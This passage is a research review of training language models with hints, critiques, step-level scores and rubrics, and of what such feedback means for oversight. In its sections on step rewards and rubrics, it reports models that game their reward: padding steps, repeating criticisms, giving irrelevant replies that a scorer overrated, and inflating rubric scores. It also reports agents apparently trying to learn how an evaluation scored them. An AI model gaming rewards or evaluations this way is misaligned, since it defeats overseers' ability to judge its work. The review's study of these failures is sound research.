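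Liao et al. and Xia et al. also saved a version of each model every 50 steps and reported the one with the best average score on the tests. Choosing the best of ten versions inflates every score a little, especially for methods whose results fluctuate. Chen et al. and Xia et al. tested their models 16 times on most benchmarks, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training. A second training run from the same starting point could easily end half a point higher or lower.

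Hints also take extra computation. SAGE took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training on the 7B model, and SAGE-Light took 1.2 times as long. Each step of Xia and colleagues' method took 2.6 times as long on the 7B model and 3.8 times as long on the 3B model, which failed more often and so needed more hints. Chen and colleagues allowed for the extra computation by giving their comparison group more rollouts, and training with hints still gave better results.

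Nearly all the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than leading systems. Hints may help a stronger model less on the same problems because there are fewer that it never solves. In Liao and colleagues' main experiment, the weakest model never solved 40 per cent of its training problems without hints and 30 per cent with them, compared with 1.3 and 1.0 per cent for the strongest. A more capable model would need harder problems, and whoever wrote the hints would have to know the answers.

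That requirement limits how far the results apply to oversight. In the mathematics experiments, hint writers had a correct answer or a full solution, and a program or another model could judge each attempt. An overseer who is unsure whether an answer is right can't use these methods as they stand. The teacher in the ALFWorld experiment wrote advice by studying failures, which is closer to what such an overseer might do. But the simulation still reported reliably whether each task had succeeded.

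### Helping now and helping later

An overseer might be able to choose hints by trying them and keeping those that raise the model's score most. That takes minutes, while training a model with each candidate takes days. Tu, Li and Wen (2026) offer some support for this shortcut in *H2R*. They collected 151 mathematics problems, each with three linked questions, and used solutions to the first two as hints for the third.

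Without any training, eight models scored an average of 5.5 points higher on the third question when given the solution to the first, and 8.0 points higher when given the solution to the second. Giving them both solutions helped more than giving either one alone, even when another model had written the solutions and some contained errors, and it helped most when both solutions were correct.

The results followed the same order in training. A 7B mathematics model solved 30 per cent of the test problems after training without hints, 39 per cent after training with solutions written by another model, and 46 per cent after training with correct solutions. The test had only 46 problems, so each one is worth about two percentage points. For a second 7B model, model-written solutions raised the score by 15 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 26). Hints from unrelated problems gave no consistent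 benefit, so the content of the hints mattered.

In this experiment, the hints that gave the most immediate help were also the best for training, but they all left the third question for the model to prove. The two measures are more likely to rank hints differently when a hint supplies the part of the work that the model most needs to learn. If that part is the decisive step, the successful rollouts give the model practice in carrying out a plan but not in finding one.

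NuRL's answer hint is the extreme case, which makes success easy but teaches the model to copy. Xia and colleagues' more explicit hints show a milder version of the same conflict. Yu and colleagues choose principles by the model's immediate score. This is safer than choosing full solutions that way, because they first remove any principle that gives away the answer.

An immediate trial is still a good way to reject bad hints. The validation step in AutoScaffold measures only how well the model does with the hint in its prompt, and removing that step lowered performance by 14 points. A hint that doesn't help while the model can read it is unlikely to help afterwards. To choose between two hints that both help, an overseer would do better to train identical copies of the model briefly with each, then compare the copies without any hints, as Zhang and colleagues did in their other experiment.

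## Training experiments with written criticism and corrected answers

An overseer can give a hint before the model attempts a problem, or write a critique afterward explaining what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it. Any lasting benefit from critiques must appear in the model's first attempts at later problems, which it makes without a critic's help.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on puzzles, competition mathematics and story writing. When the model answered poorly, a larger model with 235 billion weights wrote a critique and the smaller model tried again. In the ordinary version of this training, each attempt receives a reward and the algorithm trains the model to increase the total.

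This training made the model better at revising its answers on a second attempt, but its first attempts were mostly no better than those of a model trained on single attempts without critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, first attempts were right 6 per cent of the time before training, 35 per cent after training with critiques and 37 per cent after training without them. The large gain in first attempts on this puzzle therefore came from the rewards, not the critiques.

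The model can earn the second reward by following the critique in its prompt, and this does not train the model to produce the improved answer when it sees only the question. That matters less where feedback will always be available, as error messages are to a model that can run its own code.

### Two ways to improve the first attempt

Song and colleagues tried two remedies. One was self-distillation, in which the model answers a question, reads the critique and writes a revision. The algorithm then removes the first answer and the critique from the prompt and treats the revision as a reply to the question alone. This training makes the model more likely to produce good revisions, and less likely to produce bad ones, on its first attempt.

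Group-relative training normally subtracts the revisions' average score from each revision's score. If the critic is so good that every revision is correct, each one gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts. If a quarter of those are correct, each correct revision gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This figure shrinks as the first attempts improve, so the critic's influence fades without a preset schedule.

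Another difficulty is that the model wrote the revision after seeing a critique and might almost never have written it without one. Strictly, the algorithm should weight each update by the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it, which is the inverse of the ratio behind hint reliance. But the ratio for a whole revision is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 500 tokens is 1 per cent less probable without the critique, the revision's weight is only 0.007, while a few unusual revisions can get enormous weights. This made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left the weighting out, and their model learns from revisions that would otherwise have had almost no weight.

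The other remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique, in addition to training it on the ordinary rewards. The algorithm shows the model a question and one of its own answers, then raises the probability the model assigns to the critic's actual words. The model can therefore learn from the critiques even when eight attempts all fail and their equal scores provide no signal. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, the untrained model succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so rewards alone gave it very little to learn from.

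The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct, with no critic present.

| Test | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts with a critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
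| MATH 500, first training set | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH 500, second training set | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

Binary Matrix is an exception to the general finding, because ordinary two-attempt training raised the first-attempt score from 12.5 to 95 per cent. On the other two puzzles, both remedies more than doubled the score. The gains in mathematics were only a few points, and Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The stories, which a language model scored from 1 to 10, averaged 6.8 with ordinary single-attempt training and 8.8 with self-distillation. Critiques also improved transfer to a broader writing test, but by much less, with scores of 5.9 and 6.7 in the same comparison.

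The researchers tested whether the critique's content mattered by replacing the critique with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation worked clearly better with full critiques on Knights and Knaves and in mathematics. With ordinary two-attempt training, the two kinds of feedback led to similar first attempts on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if neither kind was affecting the first attempt.

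This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a detailed critique than from a verdict. But the critic had about thirty times as many weights as the model it criticised, and none of the comparison methods trained the small model on the large one's answers, so the experiment can't separate the value of criticism from the value of access to a much more capable model.

### Verdicts, answers and step-by-step critiques

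Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three levels of critique in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. The lowest stated that the solution was incorrect, the next added the right answer, and the highest was a step-by-step evaluation by GPT-4o. They began with a 7B model whose scores had stopped improving under ordinary training. The model still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions, and they asked it to revise those attempts.

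The next experiment used the critiques in training, with a method called Critique-GRPO. When every attempt at a question fails, the model writes revisions, and the algorithm adds some of them to the group, preferring correct ones. This restores the mix of success and failure that group-relative training needs. The last two columns give average scores on eight tests taken without critiques.

| Critique | Failed questions the 7B model then solved | Score after training, 7B model | Score after training, 8B model |
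|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Verdict | 7% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Verdict and right answer | 7% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 55% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

With step-by-step critiques, the model corrected its answers to nearly eight times as many questions as with bare verdicts, but after training the critiques' advantage was only two or three points. Similarly, the LISP students who read explanations of their errors made fewer mistakes during practice but did no better in the exam. Even the 7 per cent of answers corrected after a bare verdict may have little to do with the verdict, because a model that retries a hard question will sometimes succeed by luck.

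The size of the benefit after training is also uncertain. For the 7B model, step-by-step critiques raised the average score by 4.4 points, but 3.7 of those came from two small tests, AMC 2023 with 40 questions and AIME 2024 with 30. The gain on the other six tests averaged about one point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Including a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions added another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to the parts of a successful revision to which the model had assigned low probability. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the revision, and critiques might help very little with a cruder algorithm.

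### Training on words alone

Both of these methods still use scores. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without them in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*. A small model, GPT-5-nano, commented on each answer. The researchers put the comment before the question and trained a 7B model to produce the answer that had received it, so the model learned which kinds of answers get which kinds of comments. To get good answers after training, they put praise such as "Accurate and clear" before a new question. The praise reveals nothing about the problem, so it isn't a hint in the usual sense.

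The model learned to connect the comments with the quality of the answers. On MATH 500 it scored 68.5 per cent when the prompt asked for praiseworthy work and 17.1 per cent when the prompt described the answer as incoherent. After further rounds in which it answered prompts asking for praiseworthy work and received new comments, it averaged 38.7 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.4 per cent for ordinary training on GPT-5-nano's scores.

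The comments contained far more information than the scores but led to the same result. Luo and colleagues also still used scores in part of their method. They used correctness to choose which answers to comment on, taking one right and one wrong answer to each question, and numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise. The model averaged 35.3 with their default settings and 38.7 when they changed how often it updated its weights. Because the tie depends on this setting, it is weak evidence for either method.

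Training on comments in the style of a casual user led to scores 2.5 points lower than training on comments in the style of a professional reviewer, but still 5.8 points above the untrained model. Vague criticism that takes little effort to write can therefore be worth collecting. Short answers earned praise for brevity, and training on that praise made answers progressively shorter, so the researchers had to remove comments about length. This feedback loop resembles reward hacking, although the training had no numerical reward.

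### Learning from an informed copy

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn feedback into a training signal for each token without asking for a revision. The model first attempts a question. A copy of the model then receives the question and the feedback, which may be an error message or a successful attempt at the same question. The copy calculates how probable each token of the original attempt is given the feedback, but writes nothing itself. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

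In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The informed copy disagreed with the function almost only where the mistake was, whereas a score would have penalized every part of the function equally. Having the informed copy reread an answer is also much faster than having it write a new one.

The method, called SDPO, scored 48.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for ordinary group-relative training. It matched the ordinary method's final score there with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for the ordinary method.

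In the coding experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on every problem with half of its test cases, then evaluated it on the same problems with all of them, so the result did not measure performance on new problems. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. It ran each method four times on each of three models.

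| Model | Change on unseen problems, ordinary training | Change on unseen problems, SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised the model's scores on its training problems by about 17 or 18 points, even on test cases that were not used in training. The model had learned to solve those problems properly, but what it learned didn't help with other problems.

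The same happened across subjects. After training on chemistry, the SDPO model scored 77.7 per cent in chemistry, compared with 68.9 for the model given ordinary training. But across biology, physics, materials science and tool use, the SDPO model's average fell by 16.6 points, while the ordinary model's rose by 1.6. SDPO lowered scores outside the training subject in four cases out of five. An overseer who tested only chemistry would have chosen SDPO and missed the drop in other subjects.

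### Why a full solution can do harm

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, attribute the harm to the model expressing less doubt. Models that reason at length often write words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" before correcting themselves. A copy that has already seen the solution does not need to express doubt. The researchers gave a 7B reasoning model different amounts of information about 100 mathematics problems and counted how often it used ten such words.

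| Information in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Finished solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model had rewritten after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with all the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written while seeing the full solution. Its score fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent on MATH 500. Training on 800 correct answers it had written without help left its scores almost unchanged. The first set had taught the model to write as confidently as if it had seen the solution, even when it had not. An overseer who checked the two sets only for correctness would have had no reason to expect a difference.

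SDPO did similar damage. When the copy's prompt contained the full solution, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40 per cent of its original value, while ordinary training raised it slightly. The loss was smaller when the prompt contained only the finished solution.

Shorter answers and less doubt go together in these results, so doubt may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the role of doubt more directly, by training models on 800 of their own reasoning traces, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. A 7B reasoning model fell from 50 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024 and corrected its own errors less often. The test has only 30 questions, so the model went from 15 correct answers to 9, but three other models also did worse.

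*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, ranks information by how much it presupposes the solution and places fully worked solutions among the riskiest kinds. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a finding that full solutions harm reasoning models more than final answers do. But the bare answer was the most harmful of NuRL's hints, probably because the model could earn its reward by copying it. In self-distillation, the model instead imitates the style of a copy of itself that has read the solution, and a full solution changes that style much more than a single number does.

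Other apparent benefits of an informed copy may not come from the information. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a related method in which the copy reads a reference solution and reasons at length, while the model being trained answers directly. Removing the solution barely changed the copy's probabilities, and most of the improvement came from imitating the longer reasoning. *MASS* (2026) proposes reducing the risk by showing the copy several versions of a solution with different parts hidden and keeping only the corrections that seem reliable.

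These failures don't necessarily apply to Song and colleagues' self-distillation. Their copy of the model read a critique of the model's own attempt, and the algorithm rewarded revisions only for being correct. Their model also wasn't a specialised reasoning model, so it may have had less useful hesitation to lose. Finding out which of these differences matters would require giving the same model critiques and full solutions under both algorithms, which none of these experiments did.

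### Criticism within a conversation

Most criticism that people give a model comes in a conversation and doesn't change its weights. Even within that conversation, models may not make full use of it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models near-perfect criticism and found that they still kept some errors. Neither the models' confidence, nor their familiarity with the data, nor the complexity of the reasoning explained this resistance. Changing how the models sampled their revisions helped only a little.

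Newer models may take criticism better, but later experiments also show models failing to use it fully. Only 36 per cent of the 7B model's revisions succeeded after step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o, though many of those critiques were faulty. Kim and colleagues' measurements are clearer evidence because their model had a correct finished solution in its prompt. It still wrote about 12,000 tokens and got 22 per cent of the answers wrong.

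*Feedback Friction* suggests training models to be more receptive to feedback. Ordinary two-attempt training does roughly that, since it improved second attempts in Song and colleagues' experiments. It is a sensible choice for an assistant that will always work with a reviewer, but a poor one for an overseer who hopes to stop reviewing, because first attempts mostly did not improve.

### Errors by AI critics

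A model that readily accepts criticism will also accept bad criticism. Only 60 per cent of GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques of the persistently failed questions were valid. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow them indiscriminately. They regard the quality of criticism as the main limit on such methods. A model that criticises its own work can't point out errors caused by something it doesn't know.

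The harm done by a wrong critique depends partly on how answers are scored. With Critique-GRPO's two simpler kinds of critique, a program compares each answer with the known one. With step-by-step critiques, the critic's verdict on the answer determines the reward, so a mistaken critic can lead the model to a wrong revision and then reward it. For work that no program can check, such as an essay or a legal argument, the critic's opinion may be the only basis for a score. Wrong critiques can affect feedback modelling even when a program sets the scores, because the method trains the model to predict the critique whether or not it is right.

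A good critic doesn't need to be large. The 7B model averaged 47.1 per cent with critiques from GPT-4o, 46.8 with critiques from a 405B Llama model, and 48.0 with critiques from a 7B model trained specifically to criticise. These gaps are too small to rank the three critics, but the 7B critic was clearly good enough. The 8B model reached 68.1 per cent when it criticised itself during training, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques.

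Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also had a weaker model write the revisions for a stronger one. The stronger model reached 65.6 per cent, about one point higher than the better of the two versions trained on scores alone. This is encouraging for an overseer less capable than the model it is correcting, but the weaker model was given the right answers, which such an overseer often wouldn't have.

### Human critics

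People also make systematic errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people judging answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one study, 192 participants discussed difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 per cent of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. Reading these made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

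These participants judged answers rather than writing critiques, but a critic has to notice an error before explaining it. An earlier experiment found that people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that this was probably because the people knew things the model didn't. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. If people mainly contribute knowledge the model lacks, their contribution will shrink as models learn more.

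Long use may make the problem worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and that people who delegate a task gradually lose the skill they need to check it. They also warn that developers may train later models on these careless judgements. Their position paper draws on research into automation and does not measure how quickly critics get worse.

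*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who did this kind of work for three months. Their statistics course had given its 159 students an AI assistant to help with exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors read anonymised conversations with it and commented on at least five a week.

The tutors could manage the workload but found the task repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They were also unsure of the goal. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as the problem in another, and several wanted shared guidance on how the assistant should behave. A model trained on comments like these would receive contradictory lessons, even if the tutors had read carefully.

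They were most troubled that they couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. The comments had none for the first two months because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before changing the assistant. In the ninth week, the researchers turned the recurring themes in the comments into new instructions for the assistant, without retraining it. Most of these instructions were to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. The tutors had independently concluded that the assistant was helping too much. The study didn't test whether students learned more after the change.

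The researchers also let tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with colleagues and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight then reported a greater sense of mastery, and the eighth reported no change. The tutors liked being able to pick the more stimulating conversations, but an assistant's mistakes in dull conversations may then go unread. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this unless the critic's work visibly affects the system or its users.

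## Training experiments that score each step

A training algorithm can use numerical scores more directly than written criticism. Step rewards, unlike an outcome reward, show where an attempt went wrong and can separate better attempts from worse ones even when all of them reach a wrong answer. But step rewards also give the model more scores to exploit.

People can't judge millions of steps, so developers usually train a second model on a smaller number of human judgements and use it to score the rest. Researchers call this second model a process reward model, or step scorer.

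### Selecting answers and training on scores

An overseer can use a step scorer to pick the best of many attempts or to train the model that makes them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tried both uses on school arithmetic problems. They first trained a 70-billion-weight model to imitate human-written solutions, then trained copies of it further using either the final answers alone or one of two scorers. The step scorer learned from human judgements of each step, and the outcome scorer learned to predict whether the final answer would be right.

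| Further training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, scorer picks from 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Outcome scorer | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Step scorer | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Selection by the scorer cut errors by almost two thirds, but it works only while the scorer is available. When the model made a single attempt without the scorer, training on step scores was hardly better than training on final answers. Uesato and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two kinds of feedback on algebra problems from another source.

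Checking only final answers did miss some faulty reasoning. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on final answers got about as many problems right as one trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions that reached the right answer, raters found a mistake in 20 per cent of the first model's, compared with 11 per cent of the second's. One such solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

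In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for step scores, but only for choosing among finished solutions. They collected 800,000 human judgements of steps in solutions to competition problems and trained a scorer on them. When the scorer chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of a 500-problem test. On recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome scorer and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores, so its first attempts were no better than before.

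A scorer that works well for selecting among a model's attempts may not work well for training the model. In selection, the scorer's mistakes matter if one of the attempts happens to contain something it overrates. Training makes whatever it overrates more common in the next round of attempts, and each round reinforces it further.

### Padding, repetition and mistaken scores

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model can collect too much total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. If every correct step is rewarded, for example, a model can increase its total by repeatedly restating the question.

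The paper proposes two remedies. One caps the scores, so that most steps score zero and only poor ones score below it. The other rewards each step by the difference between neighbouring scores, so that most of the scores cancel, much as potentials do in reward shaping. Both limit the reward a model can gain by padding. The cap works best alongside an outcome reward, because under the cap alone a model can avoid any penalty by writing nothing.

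An AI critic can exploit detailed scores too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a critic to match criticism written by people. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the critic covered, the critic produced far too many criticisms. The researchers then penalized surplus criticisms, but after longer training the critic began repeating identical ones. Its reward for the criticisms rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

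These failures have two possible causes. A scorer may give a high score to a bad step, or every score may be accurate but the algorithm may combine them in a way that favours bad work. Padding with true statements is a problem with how scores are combined, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't prevent it. Inaccurate scores can occur just as easily when a scorer gives one overall mark.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model without using learned scorers on reasoning tasks, either for steps or for final results, though it did use them to judge helpfulness and safety on general requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for rejecting step scorers. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, the paper reports that a learned scorer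 leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates training. It still describes step scorers as good for choosing among finished answers.

On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek instead used programs to check final answers and formatting. During this training, an early version of the model improved its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This shows how much a model can learn from outcome rewards, but not how much better or worse step scores would have done, because DeepSeek did not publish a matching run that used them.

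*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) supports the first two reasons. The paper divided reasoning into steps by sentences, lines or explicit markers, and scored the steps with a language model, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None of these designs helped on either of the two datasets, at any of the three model sizes. Any plausible score suited only one type of problem.

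For some tasks, a program can check the steps as well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes testing whether each operation's input and output have the required type. A model can't pass this check by writing persuasively, but a wrong step can still pass if its input and output have the right types.

Scoring conduct in more detail has another risk, because penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them. Models may also try to learn how they are scored. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents in one cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

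### The sum and the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of the exploitation on how reinforcement learning usually combines step scores, which is to credit each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. They propose judging a solution by its worst step instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero.

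Suppose a model sets up a problem well but makes a mistake in the calculation. The table shows the credit each step gets before the algorithm subtracts the average for other attempts.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum rule | Credit under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| List the known quantities | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Plan the calculation | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
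| Multiply incorrectly | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Use the incorrect product | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The sum rule rewards the opening of a failed solution and penalises the calculation. The worst-step rule gives the same penalty to every step that led to the mistake. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the worst-step rule, multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1). Here, that puts about 95 per cent of the weight on the step that scored −0.9.

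Comparing whole solutions shows what each rule encourages.

| Solution | Total under the sum rule | Value under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| The failed solution above | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Only its first three steps | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| A correct solution with five steps, each scoring 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| The correct solution with ten restatements added, each scoring 0.8 | 12.0 | 0.8 |

Under the sum rule, a model that often miscalculates earns more reward by planning and never calculating. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model with the sum rule. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average test score had fallen from 39.5 to about 30.

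The worst-step rule removes the reward for padding, but a model that stops after a good opening still gets as much reward as one that solves the problem. With step scores alone, exploitation returned at about training step 270. The model began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. These got high scores because the scorer bases each step's score only on the text up to that point, regardless of whether anything follows. The fault is in the scorer, and changing how the algorithm combines the scores only delayed the problem.

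Adding outcome rewards on a small share of the problems helped. Cheng and colleagues used step scores on about 8,000 training problems and supplied correct answers for a tenth of them. They tested three models on five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per question and no scorer.

| Reward during training | General 7B model | Mathematics 7B model | Mathematics 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
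| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome rewards on every problem | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step rewards, worst-step rule | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step rewards, with outcome rewards on a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best on all three models, but nearly all of its advantage on the mathematics 7B model came from the small AMC 2023 test. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 46.0, compared with 45.3 for outcome rewards. The gains for the general 7B model were spread more evenly, so they are better evidence that the combination helps. Step rewards also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30 per cent of the training steps.

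Cheng and colleagues reported results for the best saved version of each model, which matters most for the runs that later broke down. An overseer with no correct answers to test against might not notice the breakdown in time. The method needed few correct answers only because the scorer had already learned from Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 human judgements.

The model also exploited how the algorithm counts steps. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average score from every step, solutions with more steps lost more, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one step. The scorer could then no longer pick out individual steps.

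### Step rewards on long tasks

A mathematics solution usually fails if one step is wrong. An attempt at a longer task may contain many good and bad decisions, and an outcome reward credits or penalises them all equally. Step rewards should therefore be more useful for longer tasks.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Choosing shots, ordering them, and trimming them to length were fairly short tasks. The fourth kind of task, the fine cut, required adding sound and transitions and took the untrained model 87 turns on average. A language model scored each turn, and Zhao and colleagues added these scores to the outcome reward, either throughout the 50 training updates or with a weight that faded to zero between updates 20 and 30.

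The models were tested without step scores on 81 tasks from six films that were not in the training data. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | Three shorter kinds of task | Fine cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.5% |
| Outcome rewards only | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.3% |
| Step rewards throughout | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 44.1% |
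| Step rewards that faded out | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 6.2% |

The model performed worse overall with step rewards throughout training than with outcome rewards alone. It looked at more footage and called its tools three times as often, but ran out of turns or time on nearly half of its attempts. Its step scores kept rising as its outcome scores fell. Looking at the footage again may be reasonable at almost any point, so a judge rating one turn at a time could approve each look even if the model never delivered a trailer. The problem would then be the feedback's level of detail more than its accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues didn't try a better judge.

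Gradually reducing the step rewards kept most of the early benefit. Nearly all of the advantage over outcome rewards came from the fine-cut task, where the score rose by 45 per cent. On that task, the judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained model's turns as good and 36 per cent as bad. When the model was choosing shots, the judge rated 55 per cent as good and 9 per cent as bad. This fits the idea that step rewards help most when attempts mix good and bad decisions, but the evidence only compares four kinds of task.

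The schedule would be hard to apply to a new task because Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the rewards after watching the other run deteriorate. An overseer wouldn't know the right moment in advance. The fine-cut scores also came entirely from a language model. A different model scored the steps, but both were versions of Google's Gemini and may have shared some preferences.

Zhao and colleagues also tried even finer feedback, using token-by-token self-distillation from an informed copy of the model, but it did not help. When the copy was given reference answers, the model scored 0.28, the same as before training. When the copy was given suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.04, as the model stopped after a few turns with hardly any reasoning.

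### Rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers often give a judge a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each question, and reward the model according to the weighted share of criteria it meets. A rubric usually scores parts of the finished answer instead of the steps towards it, but developers still have to decide how detailed the scoring should be.

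Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's errors from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7B model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models check the results. The weak judge agreed with those models on about 80 per cent of criteria, and the strong judge on 92 per cent.

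At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the difference in results came from the judges' accuracy.

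Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted content that was on topic but didn't meet the criterion. More precise criteria might prevent some of these errors, but the strong judge made only about a seventh as many as the other judge with the same criteria.

A better judge did not solve the other problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. It also reports that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and their factual accuracy declined.

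Suppose, for example, that a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine for mentioning particular facts and one for avoiding dangerous errors. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 0.5. A longer answer with seven of the facts and a dangerous error scores 0.7. Even if the judge marks every criterion correctly, training will favour the dangerous answer. The problem is what the rubric leaves out or gives too little weight, and adding more criteria for facts would make it worse.

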